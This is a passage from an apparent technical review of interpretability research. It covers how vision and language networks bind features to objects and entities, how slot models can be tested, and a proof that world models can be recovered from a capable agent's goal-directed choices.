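Li and colleagues also intervened at layer 18. They shuffled the binding vectors among the patches of each image, then retrained a small network to outline the objects. The overlap between its outlines of individual objects and the true outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they instead gave every patch the average binding vector of its true object, the overlap rose to 37.0%. This improvement points more specifically to binding than the drop does, since scrambling any useful part of the activations might do similar damage. They caution that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

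A follow-up suggests that the headline accuracy exaggerates how well these networks hold objects together. Two patches of the same object are usually close to each other, so a probe can score well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probability of a "same object" answer depends on the distance $d$ between two patches that really do share an object, and fitted the formula

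$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

For DINOv3 on a standard set of photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart, so at long range the probe was more likely to split an object than to join it. The distance-dependent part of the probability shrank to about 37% of its value with every additional 5.5 patches of separation. Accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 or more.

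The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to separate two objects of the same class, such as two chairs, than two objects of different classes. Simple similarity between the patches' features produced a gap of only about 5 or 6 points, so similar appearance explains less than half of the effect. The probe's gap reached 27.8 points among small objects in the second set of photographs, where binding was strongest. Partly hidden objects were no harder to bind once Singal compared objects of equal size. The study has no interventions, so it can't show whether the network uses this signal or what causes the decline with distance.

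Even perfect binding in a still image would only group the patches in that image, so a test of tracking needs at least two frames. Suppose two identical cars trade places in full view, and a probe compares the left car's binding vector before the exchange with both cars' vectors afterwards. If the vector matches the car now on the left, it encodes position. Li and colleagues think that the network at first relies on position to separate similar objects, which makes this outcome likely. DINOv2 also processes each frame separately, so it has no information about the exchange. For the vector to follow the original car, the network would need a memory of earlier frames.

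### Entities in a text

Language models have to solve a related problem, which is connecting facts to the right people and things. Li and colleagues summarise work by Feng and Steinhardt (2023) and by Dai and colleagues (2024), who found that language models link an attribute to its subject through a short code added to the activations. If a text says that Alice lives in Shanghai and Bob lives in Paris, swapping the codes for the two cities should make the model answer that Alice lives in Paris. This is a stronger causal test than shuffling, because it should produce a specific wrong answer rather than a general loss of accuracy. Codes that are close together are hard to tell apart, which could cause problems in a text with many people or objects.

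A model can link Alice to Shanghai without tracking anything that changes. To test tracking, researchers could write a text in which a diamond is in a red box, an identical copy is in a blue box, and someone then swaps the two stones. The model should answer that the original is now in the blue box. Researchers could then exchange the model's codes for the two stones before the sentence about the swap. If the codes stand for the stones, the model should place the original in the red box, and later facts about "the original" should attach to the stone there. The later answers should become inconsistent if the codes stand for the boxes or for positions in the text.

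Finding every copy of such a code may also be difficult. In the robot-control network MolmoAct2, for example, several words carried the target's position. In such cases, editing only the noun could leave the rest of the network using the old information.

### When the candidate already has a name

With a slot model, the designer can skip much of this search. If the decoder shows that slot 3 covers the diamond, slot 3 is the obvious candidate. Mini and colleagues had to look through 128 channels and still missed some of the circuits that respond to cheese. A slot is also simple to edit, because its information is in one vector rather than spread over patches.

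But the obvious candidate may be wrong, because a slot can drift, as the kayaker's did, or swap with another. The weakness that Singal measured may also carry over to slots, because many slot models build on features from DINO networks. This would fit the earlier finding that such features led slots to group several people or dogs together. A good outline also doesn't prove that the network's decisions depend on the slot, since an agent might get the information it needs elsewhere.

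A designer should therefore test a named slot as strictly as an unlabelled channel, by checking that the slot keeps tracking the diamond when an identical stone passes close by, and that editing the slot changes how the agent acts toward the diamond. MooG's tokens need an extra step, since several of them may together represent one diamond.

### A world model recovered from behaviour

All these methods look inside the network. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that for a sufficiently capable agent, behaviour alone can be enough to recover a world model. They consider an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, and the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state.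 An estimate $\hat P$ computed from the agent's choices then satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P = 0.5$ and $n = 201$, the error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent ($\delta = 0$) and at most about 0.07 for one that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent ($\delta = 0.5$).

The method gives the agent a choice between two mutually exclusive goals. For example, one goal could be that a certain push moves the block at most three times in ten attempts, and the other that it does so more than three times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen, and a capable agent chooses the likelier one. Changing the threshold until the choice flips gives an estimate of the probability that the push moves the block. In a small simulation with 20 states and five actions, the method worked well on average even though the agents failed completely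 at some goals.

In their proof, Richens and colleagues assume a finite set of states that the agent fully observes, and they define every goal in terms of those states. Their procedure recovers how likely each state is to follow another, but not how to divide the world into states or variables. It also doesn't show where the world model is in the network or whether the agent uses it to plan. They add that the recovered probabilities are usually not enough to determine which of two variables at the same moment causes the other, so these would not show where a causal boundary lies. They leave open what an agent would have to learn when it sees only part of its world, as it usually does when a diamond is in a drawer.

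Suppose an agent can move two identical blocks around the ring. If each state records only which cells are full, there are 28 states, and the goal of bringing block A to cell 0 can't be defined because no state records which block is A. The recovered model will then have 28 states whether or not the agent keeps track of A. If each state also records which block is which, there are 56 states and the goal can be defined, but the agent's observations now include each block's identity.
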